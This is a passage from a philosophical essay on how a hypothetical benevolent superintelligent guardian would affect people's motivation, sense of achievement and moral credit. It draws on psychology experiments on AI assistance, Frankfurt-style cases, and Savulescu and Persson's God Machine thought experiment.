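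Understanding is also less central for the twelve researchers than for mathematicians. Hardly anyone would make sick children wait until a human could explain how the cure worked. The researchers could study the formula afterwards and would probably learn more biology from it than from four more years of their own experiments.

### Chess and Go with unbeatable machines

Chess players have lived with superior machines for much longer than mathematicians have. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, says that the chess app on his phone can now play at grandmaster level. According to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?*, in 2023 Magnus Carlsen, then the world's strongest player, would have had no practical chance of beating the leading free program. People still play chess and still follow matches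 between humans.

Computers have probably improved human chess. Kasparov used them to prepare for opponents long before a computer could beat him. Wilkenfeld recounts that in 1987 Kasparov spent two days studying eight German players' previous games in an early chess database, then beat them by seven points to one. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* describes today's top players as human-machine hybrids, because they use ideas they could have got only from a superhuman program and play at a far higher level than before. Critics find the result coldly mechanical. Both are opinions about the quality of elite chess. A rise in quality wouldn't show that more people play or that they enjoy it more, but it does suggest that a superior machine can help human skill grow. Lee's complaint that people no longer feel awe at originality could also be true.

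Klowden and Tao point out that people regarded good chess as a sign of intelligence until machines became better at it, and then largely abandoned the test. Chess players lost some standing outside the game, but they have kept most of what they had within it. Chess was never useful in the way that a proof or a cure is, so machines took no usefulness away. The rules of human competition exclude machines. And every game is new, so a program that can beat everyone doesn't use up the games that people have yet to play.

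Some mathematicians are trying to set up something similar. Buzzard describes the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members promise not to publish AI-generated work and can choose to give up AI in their research altogether. Scholze, a prominent member, has said that he will "die on that hill". Such a group could preserve the craft of mathematics for people who love it, and its members could admire each other's proofs as chess players admire each other's games. Its rules would be harder to enforce than those of chess, because a chess match is played in an afternoon in front of an arbiter, while a proof may take years of private work. Members would also have to decide what to do when a machine publishes the theorem they are working on. They could finish their own proof without reading the machine's, but the answer would already be available to everyone else.

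## What psychology finds when people's success is assisted

Experiments can show how most people would react to being helped, or to knowing that help was available, though only for small tasks. Individual stories can't show this. Lee Sedol stopped enjoying Go after a machine surpassed him, while chess players have carried on for decades since machines surpassed them.

Psychologists mostly ask people how interesting a task was and how competent they felt while doing it, and watch whether they continue when they are free to stop. These measures can give different results. Someone may feel very competent at a task that bores them, or keep going with a puzzle that makes them feel stupid.

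### The need for competence

Much of this research draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they argue that everyone has innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. Competence means having an effect on the world and getting the results one values. Autonomy means acting willingly, which is compatible with relying on others. Relatedness means caring for people and being cared for. They call these needs because people do badly without them.

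People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it interests them, without needing a separate reward. They don't have to be trying to feel competent. In one of Deci and Ryan's examples, a man sits down at the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music. He isn't playing to satisfy a need, but he wouldn't enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if he felt unable to master the piece.

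In early experiments, praise increased intrinsic motivation and criticism reduced it, and a later study found that changes in how competent people felt explained the effect. But praise helped only when people felt responsible for doing well. If this applies to the twelve researchers, congratulations on the cure will encourage them only if they believe they found it. A guardian that hid its help would preserve that belief unless it later admitted to having arranged everything.

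Rewards can also reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci and Ryan cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies in which tangible rewards for doing an interesting task made people less inclined to do it for its own sake, though they acknowledge the effect is controversial. They think such rewards make people feel controlled. Threats, deadlines and surveillance had similar effects in other experiments, so a superintelligence that visibly watched people work, ready to step in, might discourage them even if it never intervened.

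But help doesn't have to be discouraging. Deci and Ryan think people are most interested in tasks that challenge them to the right degree, and a guardian could choose such tasks very well. It is less clear whether this would satisfy the need for competence, because Deterding and Guckelsberger (2026) find three distinct elements in the theory's definitions of the word. These elements match unevenly with how researchers measure competence and with what the theory says about challenge. For example, a person who always gets the result she wants may feel effective without becoming more skilled.

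### The effort paradox

People usually avoid effort, yet they often value things more when they have worked for them. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence for both tendencies. Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more work, and people accept smaller rewards to escape hard thinking. But rats also place more value on food they have worked hard to get, and animals of many species will work for food even when they could get the same food without working.

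Inzlicht and colleagues set out a simple model of how people decide how hard to try. The expected value of an amount of effort is

(chance of each outcome, given the effort × value of that outcome, added up over all outcomes) + value of the effort itself.

The last term is usually negative, because effort is unpleasant, but it can be positive for people who enjoy effort. Effort may also increase the value of the outcome, so that success feels better after hard work.

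In the model, a known backstop can weaken the motivation to work carefully. Suppose a researcher values a cure at 100 units, and careful work takes 20 units of effort while careless work takes none. Without a guardian, careful work has a 60 per cent chance of producing a cure and careless work a 5 per cent chance, so careful work is worth 40 units to her (60 minus 20) and careless work 5. If she knows that the guardian will supply a cure whenever the team fails, careful work is worth 80 (100 minus 20) and careless work 100, so she has a reason to work carelessly.

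She would still work carefully if she enjoyed the work enough to make up for the effort, or if she valued the cure over 20 per cent more because she had worked for it. Experiments on the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to value things more because they made them, suggest that this increase can be large.

*The IKEA Effect*, by Norton, Mochon and Ariely, describes four studies with storage boxes, origami and Lego. In the origami experiment, beginners folded paper frogs and cranes, mostly not very well. The experimenters then offered to sell them their own creations and, according to Ariely's account for Duke CE, asked each of them to write down the most they would pay. People who had folded nothing also made offers for the same animals. According to Alfred, the builders offered about 23 cents on average and the others about 5 cents, and the builders valued their work nearly as highly as outsiders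 valued origami by experts. In the box experiment, Coglode reports, 52 people received either a finished IKEA box or the parts for one, and those who assembled it were willing to pay 63 per cent more. The effect disappeared if people took their creations apart again or failed to finish them.

It would be rash to assume that because people place extra value on storage boxes they made themselves, they would do the same with a cure for a fatal disease. The effect doesn't always appear even for smaller things. *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment (one whose design is fixed in advance) in which people built their own investment portfolios. They felt more attached to the portfolios they had built, but they neither valued them more highly nor traded them differently. In research with children, the effort a child put into making something didn't affect how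 much they valued it, so the effect may depend on a feeling that the thing is one's own rather than on hard work.

The IKEA effect is also a reason to be careful with people's judgements of their own achievements. A beginner who thinks her lopsided origami crane is nearly as good as an expert's is mistaken about the crane. The researchers' pride in their discovery would be equally poor evidence of its value.

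Inzlicht and colleagues report that people give more to a cancer charity when the fundraising involves a five-mile run than when it involves a picnic. But if there is an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same cause, people become less willing to take part in the effortful event. Charity runners, like surgeons and unlike climbers, presumably care most about the result, so the visible presence of a superintelligence that could help, even if it doesn't, might discourage people most from the work they do for others.

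### Success that people can't account for

Berglas and Jones (1978), in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success*, studied people whose success did not depend on how well they had performed. Some college students worked on problems they could solve, and others worked on problems that had no solution. In the first of two experiments, the experimenters told all the students that they had done well. Expecting a second test on similar problems, the students then chose between a drug that would supposedly improve their performance and one that would supposedly impair it.

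Men who had received the insoluble problems were the only group to prefer the drug that would make them do worse. Women did not show the effect. A second experiment found the same preference among men who had succeeded for no reason they could see. Berglas and Jones called this self-handicapping, creating an obstacle to one's own success to have an excuse for failing. The men presumably suspected that they couldn't repeat their success, and the drug would let them fail without seeming less able. Thompson, in *Re-examining the effects of noncontingent success on self-handicapping behaviour*, says that people are more likely to handicap themselves after undeserved success than after undeserved failure.

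Nobody told the students that their results were false, but those with insoluble problems could tell that they had been guessing. Hidden help from a guardian might fail in the same way. The junior researcher who noticed the neglected culture had reason to think she had been observant, but a careless researcher who kept making discoveries might wonder why. She might then avoid any project that would properly test her ability, because she was afraid of losing the reputation she had gained from help meant to encourage her.

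The experiments don't show how long such a fear would last. The students faced one retest, which they expected to take without help. Someone whose guardian never let her fail would have less and less reason to expect a bad result, although she might still wonder whether her successes were her own.

### Help with aiming

Video games are a closer parallel to a guardian that improves people's real performance, because many shooting games secretly help players aim. "Bullet magnetism" bends a shot that would narrowly miss so that it hits the target. An "area cursor" counts a hit if the target is anywhere within a small region, instead of at a single point. According to the review *Aim Assistance in Video Games* (2026), these techniques can narrow the score gap between stronger and weaker players without being too noticeable, which makes matches more competitive and enjoyable.

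Bullet magnetism is much like a guardian nudging Archie's arrow, but skill still matters. The game helps only when a player's aim is already close, so a player who points the gun at the ceiling still misses, and even a weak player has to do most of the aiming for each hit.

In *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Game*, Depping and colleagues (2016) studied the effect of telling players about this help. *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games*, a review of ten studies of attempts to even up matches, concludes that game designers have long been wrong to assume they should hide it. Telling players about the help did not make the games less enjoyable. In several of the studies, players who knew about it felt more competent and more absorbed in the game, and players said they preferred to know and to have some say in it.

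These results are encouraging for a guardian willing to be honest. Players may have taken most of the credit for their improved aim, or may have liked understanding why they were suddenly doing so well. Such studies tend to be small, though. *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* was well designed, separately varying whether players got help and whether they knew about it, but its first study had only nine players, four of whom had upper-limb disabilities.

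Players who hear about aim assistance also have little at stake, since most people don't base their self-image on a few rounds of an experimental game. They can see roughly what the help did. No experiment has tested anything like the case of a scientist who learns at sixty that a guardian arranged her best discovery. She would have to reconsider her career, and she might never find out which parts of it had been her own work.

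### Working with AI, then without it

Since 2025, several groups have tested how people feel about their work after an AI has helped them. Fortune (2025) describes four experiments by Wu and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which about 3,500 people did tasks such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. When the ChatGPT users worked alone, they reported an 11 per cent fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20 per cent rise in boredom.

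How people use the AI seems to matter. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues had about 270 professionals do a writing task without AI, with an AI, or by copying and pasting the AI's answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that copying reduced people's sense that the work was theirs by nearly 20 per cent, and their confidence and the meaning they found in the work by nearly 10 per cent. The losses in confidence and meaning persisted through the second task. People who had developed their own ideas with the AI felt much the same as those who had worked without it.

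On the first task, people who copied also reported enjoyment and satisfaction with the result up to 29 per cent higher than people who wrote by hand. Once the copiers had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21 per cent below that of people who had written by hand throughout. Copying therefore made the first task more enjoyable but less meaningful, and a guardian that asked people only whether they were enjoying themselves would have missed the problem.

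Ratings like these are self-reports. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) observed behaviour in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In three randomised experiments, they gave some participants a GPT-5 sidebar that already had the answer to each problem, so participants could get it just by typing "answer?". They then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers didn't affect their pay, so skipping was a fairly direct sign of giving up.

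| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help / without it | Skipped after AI help / without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions, better controls | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (could be chance) |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The differences in problems solved were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping was too small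 to distinguish from chance.

The decline was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users in the second experiment who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had never had the AI. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more determined to begin with.

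Studies of writing find a similar loss of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI assistance each reduced writers' sense of ownership by about one point on the rating scale, and personalising the help restored nearly half a point. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people can feel more ownership if they have to write longer instructions to the AI, which gives them back some of the effort. The same paper describes an earlier study in which people who let an AI write a whole postcard didn't feel that the message was theirs, but didn't regard the AI as its author either. In another, writers felt less ownership when the AI did the writing, but were still willing to accept lower pay to have its help.

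### Merely knowing that a machine did it

In most of these experiments, people used the AI. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested something closer to living alongside a capable machine. They asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging the public to drink more water. Everyone rated the same slogans, but a random half were told that a marketing professional had written them, and the rest were told that an AI had. At the end, participants could offer a slogan of their own.

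People who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute a slogan. Only 26 per cent of all participants contributed one, so this was a relative fall of about 13 per cent, and it came mainly from the Dutch participants. In *When people think AI did the creative work*, a Brookings summary of their research, Nikolova and colleagues point out that participants judged a machine's supposed output but never worked with the machine.

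The participants also rated the slogans as worse when they believed an AI had written them, so their discouragement didn't come from thinking the machine superior. A superintelligence might discourage them much more, because they would have good reason to believe it could write better slogans than they could. But if the effect comes from a dislike of AI writing, people who admired the machine might be happy to join in.

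Other findings are less gloomy. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which labelling work as AI-made increased people's effort on a later task, though the two experiments measured effort differently. They also cite large surveys that find little or no connection between exposure to AI at work and job satisfaction. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* lists reviews and experiments in which students became more motivated when they learned with AI. A student who can get an explanation at midnight may keep working on a problem she would otherwise have given up on. The difference between getting an explanation and getting a finished answer may account for some of the disagreement between studies.

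### What carries over to life with a guardian

The evidence best supports a modest claim, that the harm from help depends on which part of a task people hand over. When they hand over the central part, they tend to feel that the result is less theirs, and when the help stops they tend to enjoy the next task less and do it worse. Help that leaves the central part to them does little or no harm. This agrees with Deci and Ryan's finding that praise motivates people only if they feel responsible for what they did. The evidence also suggests that a guardian that repaired the laboratory's freezer would be less discouraging than one that suggested the protein.

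But most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour. Liu and colleagues' participants did fractions for a few dollars, not as a career they had chosen. The twelve researchers care about the children, and some of them would presumably keep working after a setback that would make a paid volunteer skip a problem. They also have more to lose if their work turns out to be unnecessary. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences matters more.

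Many of the experiments also measure the effects of losing help. Participants did worst after the experimenters took the AI away, but a superintelligent guardian could stay permanently. People would then seldom face the second task that Wu's participants found boring, and their weaker skills would rarely show. The situation would be different if the superintelligence withheld its help, because people would have to work unaided while knowing how easily it could do the work. The fundraising and slogan experiments are closer to that situation, and in both, people became less willing to make an effort.

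These findings don't show that assisted work is worth less. The copiers in the writing experiment may have called their work less meaningful because they correctly noticed that they had contributed little, or they may have just felt worse about work that was as valuable to its readers as before. The origami experiment shows that people can also overrate work they did themselves. The ratings still matter, because being bored or doubting their abilities is bad for people, and a benevolent guardian would care about that whatever philosophers decided about achievement.

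People might also get used to a guardian. In a study by Noy and Zhang, cited by Nikolova and colleagues, access to ChatGPT raised people's job satisfaction, but the gain had disappeared after two weeks. Distress might fade in the same way, and the mathematicians who grieved in the autumn of 2026 had only had weeks to adjust. People born under a guardian would have no memory of being needed in the old way, so they might not miss it.

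Liu and colleagues suggest that people who often see an AI finish a task in seconds come to expect that speed. Working alone then feels harder than it used to, so they ask for help again and become even less patient. Liu and colleagues compare this with the way people get used to a higher income and stop being pleased by it. They also suggest that people who rarely work alone never find out what they are capable of. Both explanations are untested, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the decline they measured would last even until the next day.

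There is some reason to think the process could be reversed. Inzlicht and colleagues describe "learned industriousness", in which people who are often rewarded for hard work come to find effort less unpleasant, even in unrelated tasks. Children and college students who had been rewarded for difficult tasks later persisted longer at other tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. A guardian could use this by making sure that effort was usually rewarded. It would have to avoid rewarding everyone equally, since people who succeed whatever they do learn nothing about the value of trying.

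Deci and Ryan give a reason not to treat contentment as proof that a person's needs are met. Hungry people look harder for food, but Deci and Ryan think people who can't satisfy a psychological need often stop trying and find substitutes. Someone whose work had never made a difference might therefore lose interest in doing anything difficult, and say truthfully that she didn't mind. Deci and Ryan would still expect her to have less vitality, which researchers could in principle measure. If she were as lively and happy as anyone else, psychologists would have found no harm, though Bradford would still say she had missed something worth having.

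## Moral credit when a superintelligence would have stepped in

A guardian could cast doubt on whether people deserve credit for acting decently, as well as for their discoveries. Suppose the researchers' statistician is tempted to leave the two deaths out of the trial report, but reports them. Unknown to her, a guardian would have changed her mind if she had been about to hide them, but it didn't need to. The deaths were going to appear in the report whatever she was inclined to do, so it isn't obvious that she deserves praise for including them.

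### Frankfurt's Jones and Black

Until the late 1960s, philosophers on both sides of the free will debate usually assumed that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. If that assumption is true, the statistician deserves no credit. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) called it the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

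Frankfurt thought much of the principle's appeal came from cases of coercion. Someone who gives in to a terrible threat couldn't have done otherwise and isn't responsible, so it is natural to think that the first fact explains the second. To separate the two, he imagined several men called Jones. Each has decided to do something for his own reasons when someone threatens him with a dreadful penalty unless he does it. A stubborn Jones, who always does what he has decided, ignores the threat and is fully responsible. A terrified Jones forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, so he isn't responsible. A reasonable Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts only for his original reasons, so Frankfurt thinks the threat doesn't affect his responsibility.

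A critic could object that the reasonable Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants another Jones to do something but prefers not to reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide as Black wishes, Black does nothing. If not, Black makes him decide and act that way, by threats, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Readers can choose whichever method they think would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never acts.

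Frankfurt concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, and deserves the same praise. Black's readiness to intervene does not explain what Jones did, because Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons if Black had never existed. When people say they couldn't help doing something, we excuse them because we assume that is why they did it. In place of the old principle, Frankfurt proposes that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise.

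The statistician keeps her credit because the guardian played no part in her decision to report the deaths. It doesn't matter that Black is sinister and the guardian is kind, since Frankfurt says that a machine, or even natural forces with no purpose, could take Black's place.

### Acting for the right reasons

She may be fully responsible for the honest report and still deserve little praise for it, for example if she wrote it to spite her boss. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly distinguishes the moral worth of an act from whether it was the right thing to do. If two people give equally to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it, both do a good thing, but only the first deserves much praise.

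Arpaly argues that people deserve praise for doing right if they act for the reasons that make the act right. She uses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a good reputation is profitable. She then imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that the profit motive always leads to right actions. In that world the grocer would never cheat anyone, but he would deserve no more praise, because he still wouldn't be responding to anything that makes fair prices right. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to be reading a great novel.

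An outside guarantee of good conduct therefore adds nothing to the grocer's moral worth and, by the same reasoning, doesn't reduce the statistician's. If she reported the deaths because future patients could die too, she acted for the reason that made reporting them right. *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley, 2022) quotes Julia Markovits's similar view that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes a rival camp, which holds that people must do the right thing because it is right. The statistician could have done that too, without the guardian intervening, so both camps can agree that her action had moral worth.

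They can also agree about acts of kindness. In an example that Cova (2017) calls typical of Frankfurt cases, John sees a child drowning and believes he could easily rescue her. If he rescues her because she is in danger, he acts for the right reason, even if an intervener would otherwise have made him do it.

Arpaly thinks that how much praise someone deserves depends on how deeply they care, so someone who keeps helping others while severely depressed deserves more than someone who gives to charity because the phone rang and her credit card was near the bed. Fearnley measures the strength of a motive by asking whether the person would also have done the right thing, for the right reasons, in a range of other normal circumstances.

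The guardian ensures that the statistician would have reported the deaths in all those circumstances, but not that she would have done so for the right reasons, so it doesn't influence her moral worth. If she would have hidden the deaths on a day when she was tired or short of money, only the guardian's intervention would have produced an honest report that day, and her own motive would still be weak. The guardian also makes weak motives harder to detect, because a statistician whose honesty depends on being well rested will have the same record of honest reports as one who would never lie.

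### Did Jones have an alternative after all?

Some defenders of the old principle reply that Jones did have an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates this with John Martin Fischer's version of the story. Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote Republican if he shows any inclination to vote Democrat. Jones votes Republican without its help. He couldn't have avoided voting Republican, but he could have avoided doing so on his own, by showing an inclination to vote Democrat and triggering the device. Fischer calls such small alternatives "flickers of freedom".

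He thinks they are too thin to ground responsibility. If the device had taken over, Jones wouldn't have chosen anything, and something would just have happened to him. It is hard to see how the possibility of Black controlling him could make him responsible for a vote he cast himself. Supporters of the flicker reply answer that even a tiny alternative may show that nothing had determined Jones's choice in advance, and that failing to choose on one's own may itself count as doing otherwise.

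This argument matters little to the statistician's credit, which she loses only if responsibility requires a larger alternative than a flicker. She had a flicker, because no guardian could have made her report the deaths unaided. If responsibility doesn't require alternatives, she didn't need one.

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet developed a more damaging objection, known as the dilemma defence. Black needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. If the sign guarantees the decision, something settled the decision in advance, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still decide the other way after Black has seen the sign and chosen not to intervene, so Jones has an alternative.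 Either way, Frankfurt hasn't shown that someone can be responsible without alternatives.

Derk Pereboom answers with a story about Joe, who is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Joe can change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and nothing determines whether one will. Even if one does, he may still cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat as soon as it detects such a reason. None occurs to him, and he cheats without interference. Nothing determined his choice, but to choose honesty he would first have needed a thought that would have set off the device.

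Other philosophers construct cases without the sign. David Hunt imagines that every neural pathway to a different decision is blocked, although the blockage never affects how Jones deliberates. In a case by Alfred Mele and David Robb, Black starts a process that will produce the decision at a certain moment unless Jones makes it himself then. Critics suspect that blocking every other path amounts to determining the choice.

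Fischer accepts that a sign may guarantee the decision, and even that Jones may then not be responsible. But he argues that Black can't be the reason, because Black did nothing. This suggests why the dilemma is less of a problem for the statistician than for Frankfurt. If something settled her decision in advance, any threat to her credit was there before the guardian. If nothing did, a guardian that relied on signs might have predicted her wrongly. She could then have hidden the deaths, so she deserves credit even by the old principle. A real superintelligence would not be omniscient, so it would probably leave her at least this chance to hide them. Only a guardian that closed off every alternative without needing a sign could take away her credit, and only if the old principle is true and flickers don't count.

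The most familiar moral arguments for the principle also fit blame better than praise. It seems unfair to blame someone for robbing a bank if she couldn't have refrained, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But this is no reason to withhold praise from someone who couldn't have avoided doing her duty. A guardian that guarantees only right choices never makes a wrong act unavoidable, so it doesn't create that unfairness.

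A different objection is that an intervener can change what people are able to do without ever acting. Neil Levy's *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* describes interveners who stand ready to help. Suppose a man is too frightened to speak in public, but a device will calm him the moment he tries. He can apparently speak in public, although the device has never done anything. If idle helpers can give people abilities, idle interveners may be able to remove them, perhaps including some that responsibility requires. Cova replies in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* that the cases can be used against the principle directly or indirectly, and that losing some abilities need not defeat both uses.

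People's views on determinism don't fully explain the disagreement. Kadri Vihvelin believes responsibility is compatible with determinism, but argues in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt's stories should not change anyone's mind. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) explains how someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility could still agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control.

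### From one Jones to a whole society

In Frankfurt's example, Jones makes a single decision, and Black has never interfered with him before. A superintelligent guardian might watch everyone for their whole lives and might already have stepped in many times.

A guardian that watches everyone makes little difference to any one person's credit. The statistician's reasons are still her own if her neighbour also has a guardian that doesn't intervene. But a universal guardian is a problem for philosophers who dismiss Frankfurt's stories of neurosurgeons with secret devices as too strange to matter. These philosophers say that responsibility requires alternatives in ordinary circumstances. Under a universal guardian, Frankfurt cases would be ordinary, so they would have to deny people credit for all their most serious choices or admit that their rule applied only to the world before the guardian.

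The guardian's readiness to step in matters more if it covers every grave choice in a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said he could "do no other" when ordered to recant. Defenders of the old principle can still praise him, because he formed his conscience through earlier choices in which he had alternatives. One encounter with Black would leave Jones with a lifetime of such choices, but a guardian might leave the statistician with no serious ones. She might still have small ones, such as whether to own up to a broken beaker, and people probably form much of their character that way. Kane doubts that an intervener could control all of a person's choices in Frankfurt's manner and leave none of them open.

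Frankfurt's argument does not support giving credit for choices in which the guardian actually intervened. Suppose 1,000 statisticians face the same temptation. 900 report the deaths unaided, and the guardian changes the minds of the other 100. All 1,000 reports are honest, but only the 900 who acted unaided deserve credit. If the guardian leaves no trace, nobody, including the statisticians, can tell who those 900 are. Someone who knew only these figures could be 90 per cent confident that any particular decision was unaided.

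Past interventions may also shape later choices. If the guardian made a young statistician honest on several occasions, honesty may have become a habit, and she may now care about patients without any help. People who trace responsibility back to earlier free choices should give her less credit, because part of her character is the guardian's work. Arpaly can give her more credit, because she thinks it depends on how much a person cares now. She says that a teacher who suddenly comes to care deeply about his students after reading a novel may be just as devoted as one who has cared for decades. This seems right if the statistician is responding to the danger to patients, but it is less convincing if she feels only a vague reluctance to lie that the guardian left behind.

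### Knowing about the backstop

Knowing about the guardian makes the greatest difference, because it can change people's reasons, though it doesn't always. The reasonable Jones knew about the threat and still acted for his own reasons, but he had decided before he heard it. People who grew up under a guardian would know about it before every decision they made. Lockie, who doubts that the Frankfurt literature can achieve its original aims, treats awareness as essential to responsibility.

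Suppose the guardian won't touch John's mind, but will lift the drowning child out of the water if he doesn't. John is free to walk away, so he satisfies even the old principle. If he doesn't know about the guardian, he swims out because he thinks the child will die, and he deserves as much credit as he would if an unnoticed lifeguard were behind the dunes. If he does know, he has lost his main reason for going in. He could still spare the child a few seconds of terror, and he would deserve credit for that kindness. Or he might just want to be a man who rescues children. He would then resemble Madame Bovary, who, as Arpaly describes her, is in love with the romance of morality. She takes up good works after one affair and loses interest when her next lover appears. If John knows about the guardian and stays on the beach, we can't conclude that he doesn't care whether the child lives.

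A guardian that corrects bad decisions can encourage a different kind of carelessness. A statistician who knew about it could stop thinking about the patients and write whatever was convenient, trusting the guardian to stop her if it mattered. If she wrote an honest report only because that was quickest, she would deserve no more praise than Kant's grocer. A conscientious statistician would probably still weigh the patients' safety as carefully as before, but she would know that the report would be honest whatever she decided.

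Courage is harder to show. According to Arpaly, Aristotle would not fully praise a man who could defend his city only because he was drunk, abnormally fearless or too skilled a soldier to find war frightening. The brave man defends it because he fears disgrace more than death. If John knows that the guardian would save him as well as the child, he is like the skilled soldier. If the guardian would save the child but not John, John would be rash to swim into a dangerous current.

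The statistician who has never heard of the guardian can be brave, because she thinks silence would protect her job and she speaks anyway. If she knew the guardian would make her speak, she would expect to lose the job whatever she decided. She could accept the loss with dignity, but she would no longer be giving up anything she could have kept by staying silent.

Restraint raises a similar problem. A man who is tempted to hit a rival, but knows that the guardian would stop his fist, may hold back because he doesn't want to hurt anyone or because the blocked punch would make him look ridiculous. Fearnley discusses a politician who helps at a food bank both to relieve suffering and to advance her career. Fearnley argues that she deserves no credit if her concern for the poor is so weak that she would stay away in many normal situations where helping would harm her career.

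Fearnley's test counts only circumstances that are normal by the standards of the actual world. Under a universal guardian, it would be abnormal for a punch to land, so her test would exclude how the man would act if his punch could land, even though that could show whether he has any restraint. He could still show some by keeping a cruel remark to himself, provided the guardian prevents only serious wrongs.

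### Credit and freedom

People can deserve full credit for what they do unaided and still have lost some of their freedom. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) imagines that someone has secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but he thinks it would be odd to say that this did no harm. He makes the same point about seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it, unaware that a machine has replaced the drugs with sugar pills. Harris opposes using a machine to prevent wrongdoing, and he regards Frankfurt's conclusion as highly controversial. But his examples would be just as strong if Frankfurt were right, because you could be responsible for staying at home without having been free to leave.

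Diéguez and Véliz (2017) note in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* that philosophers commonly attribute two features to free will, self-determination and the availability of alternatives. Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two corresponding kinds of control with the example of Sally, a learner driver who steers right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have steered the car right himself. Sally has "guidance control" because she steers the car herself, but she lacks "regulative control" because she couldn't have made it go another way. The honest statistician likewise guided her own decision but couldn't have made it come out differently.

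Frankfurt's argument also doesn't establish whether a world with Black in it is as good as one without him. Frankfurt compares a single act with and without an idle intervener, and concludes that the person who acts is equally responsible in both cases. Among the 1,000 statisticians, the guardian leaves 900 with all the credit they would have had anyway. It also produces 100 honest reports that may save patients' lives, and takes from all 1,000 the power to lie about a death. To decide whether that is a good exchange, we would need to know how valuable the power to do serious wrong is to people who never use it.

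## A machine that prevents wrongdoing, and the freedom to fall

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine a machine that takes away people's power to commit grave wrongs, and they argue that the world might be better with it. The bioethicist John Harris thinks it would be "a million times worse than Milton's God". Their debate is the fullest discussion of what people who have done nothing wrong would lose under such prevention.

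### How the God Machine works

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine that by 2050 genetic engineers have altered people's neurons to emit a signal when they fire and to respond to light of the right frequency. A worldwide network carries the signals to a self-improving computer, the God Machine, which monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions and can change them within nanoseconds.

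The machine intervenes only when someone has formed an intention to murder and is certain to act on it. It then alters the intention, and the would-be murderer changes his mind. He notices nothing odd. He feels revulsion at killing an innocent person and attributes it to a good moral education. People know that the machine exists and suspect that it sometimes acts, but nobody knows how often. It rarely needs to, because a programme of moral enhancement, using biomedical and other means, has made almost everyone kinder and fairer.

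The machine ignores small wrongs such as minor lies. People disagreed about whether it should stop adultery and cheating in exams, until the machine itself decided to prevent only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons then closed.

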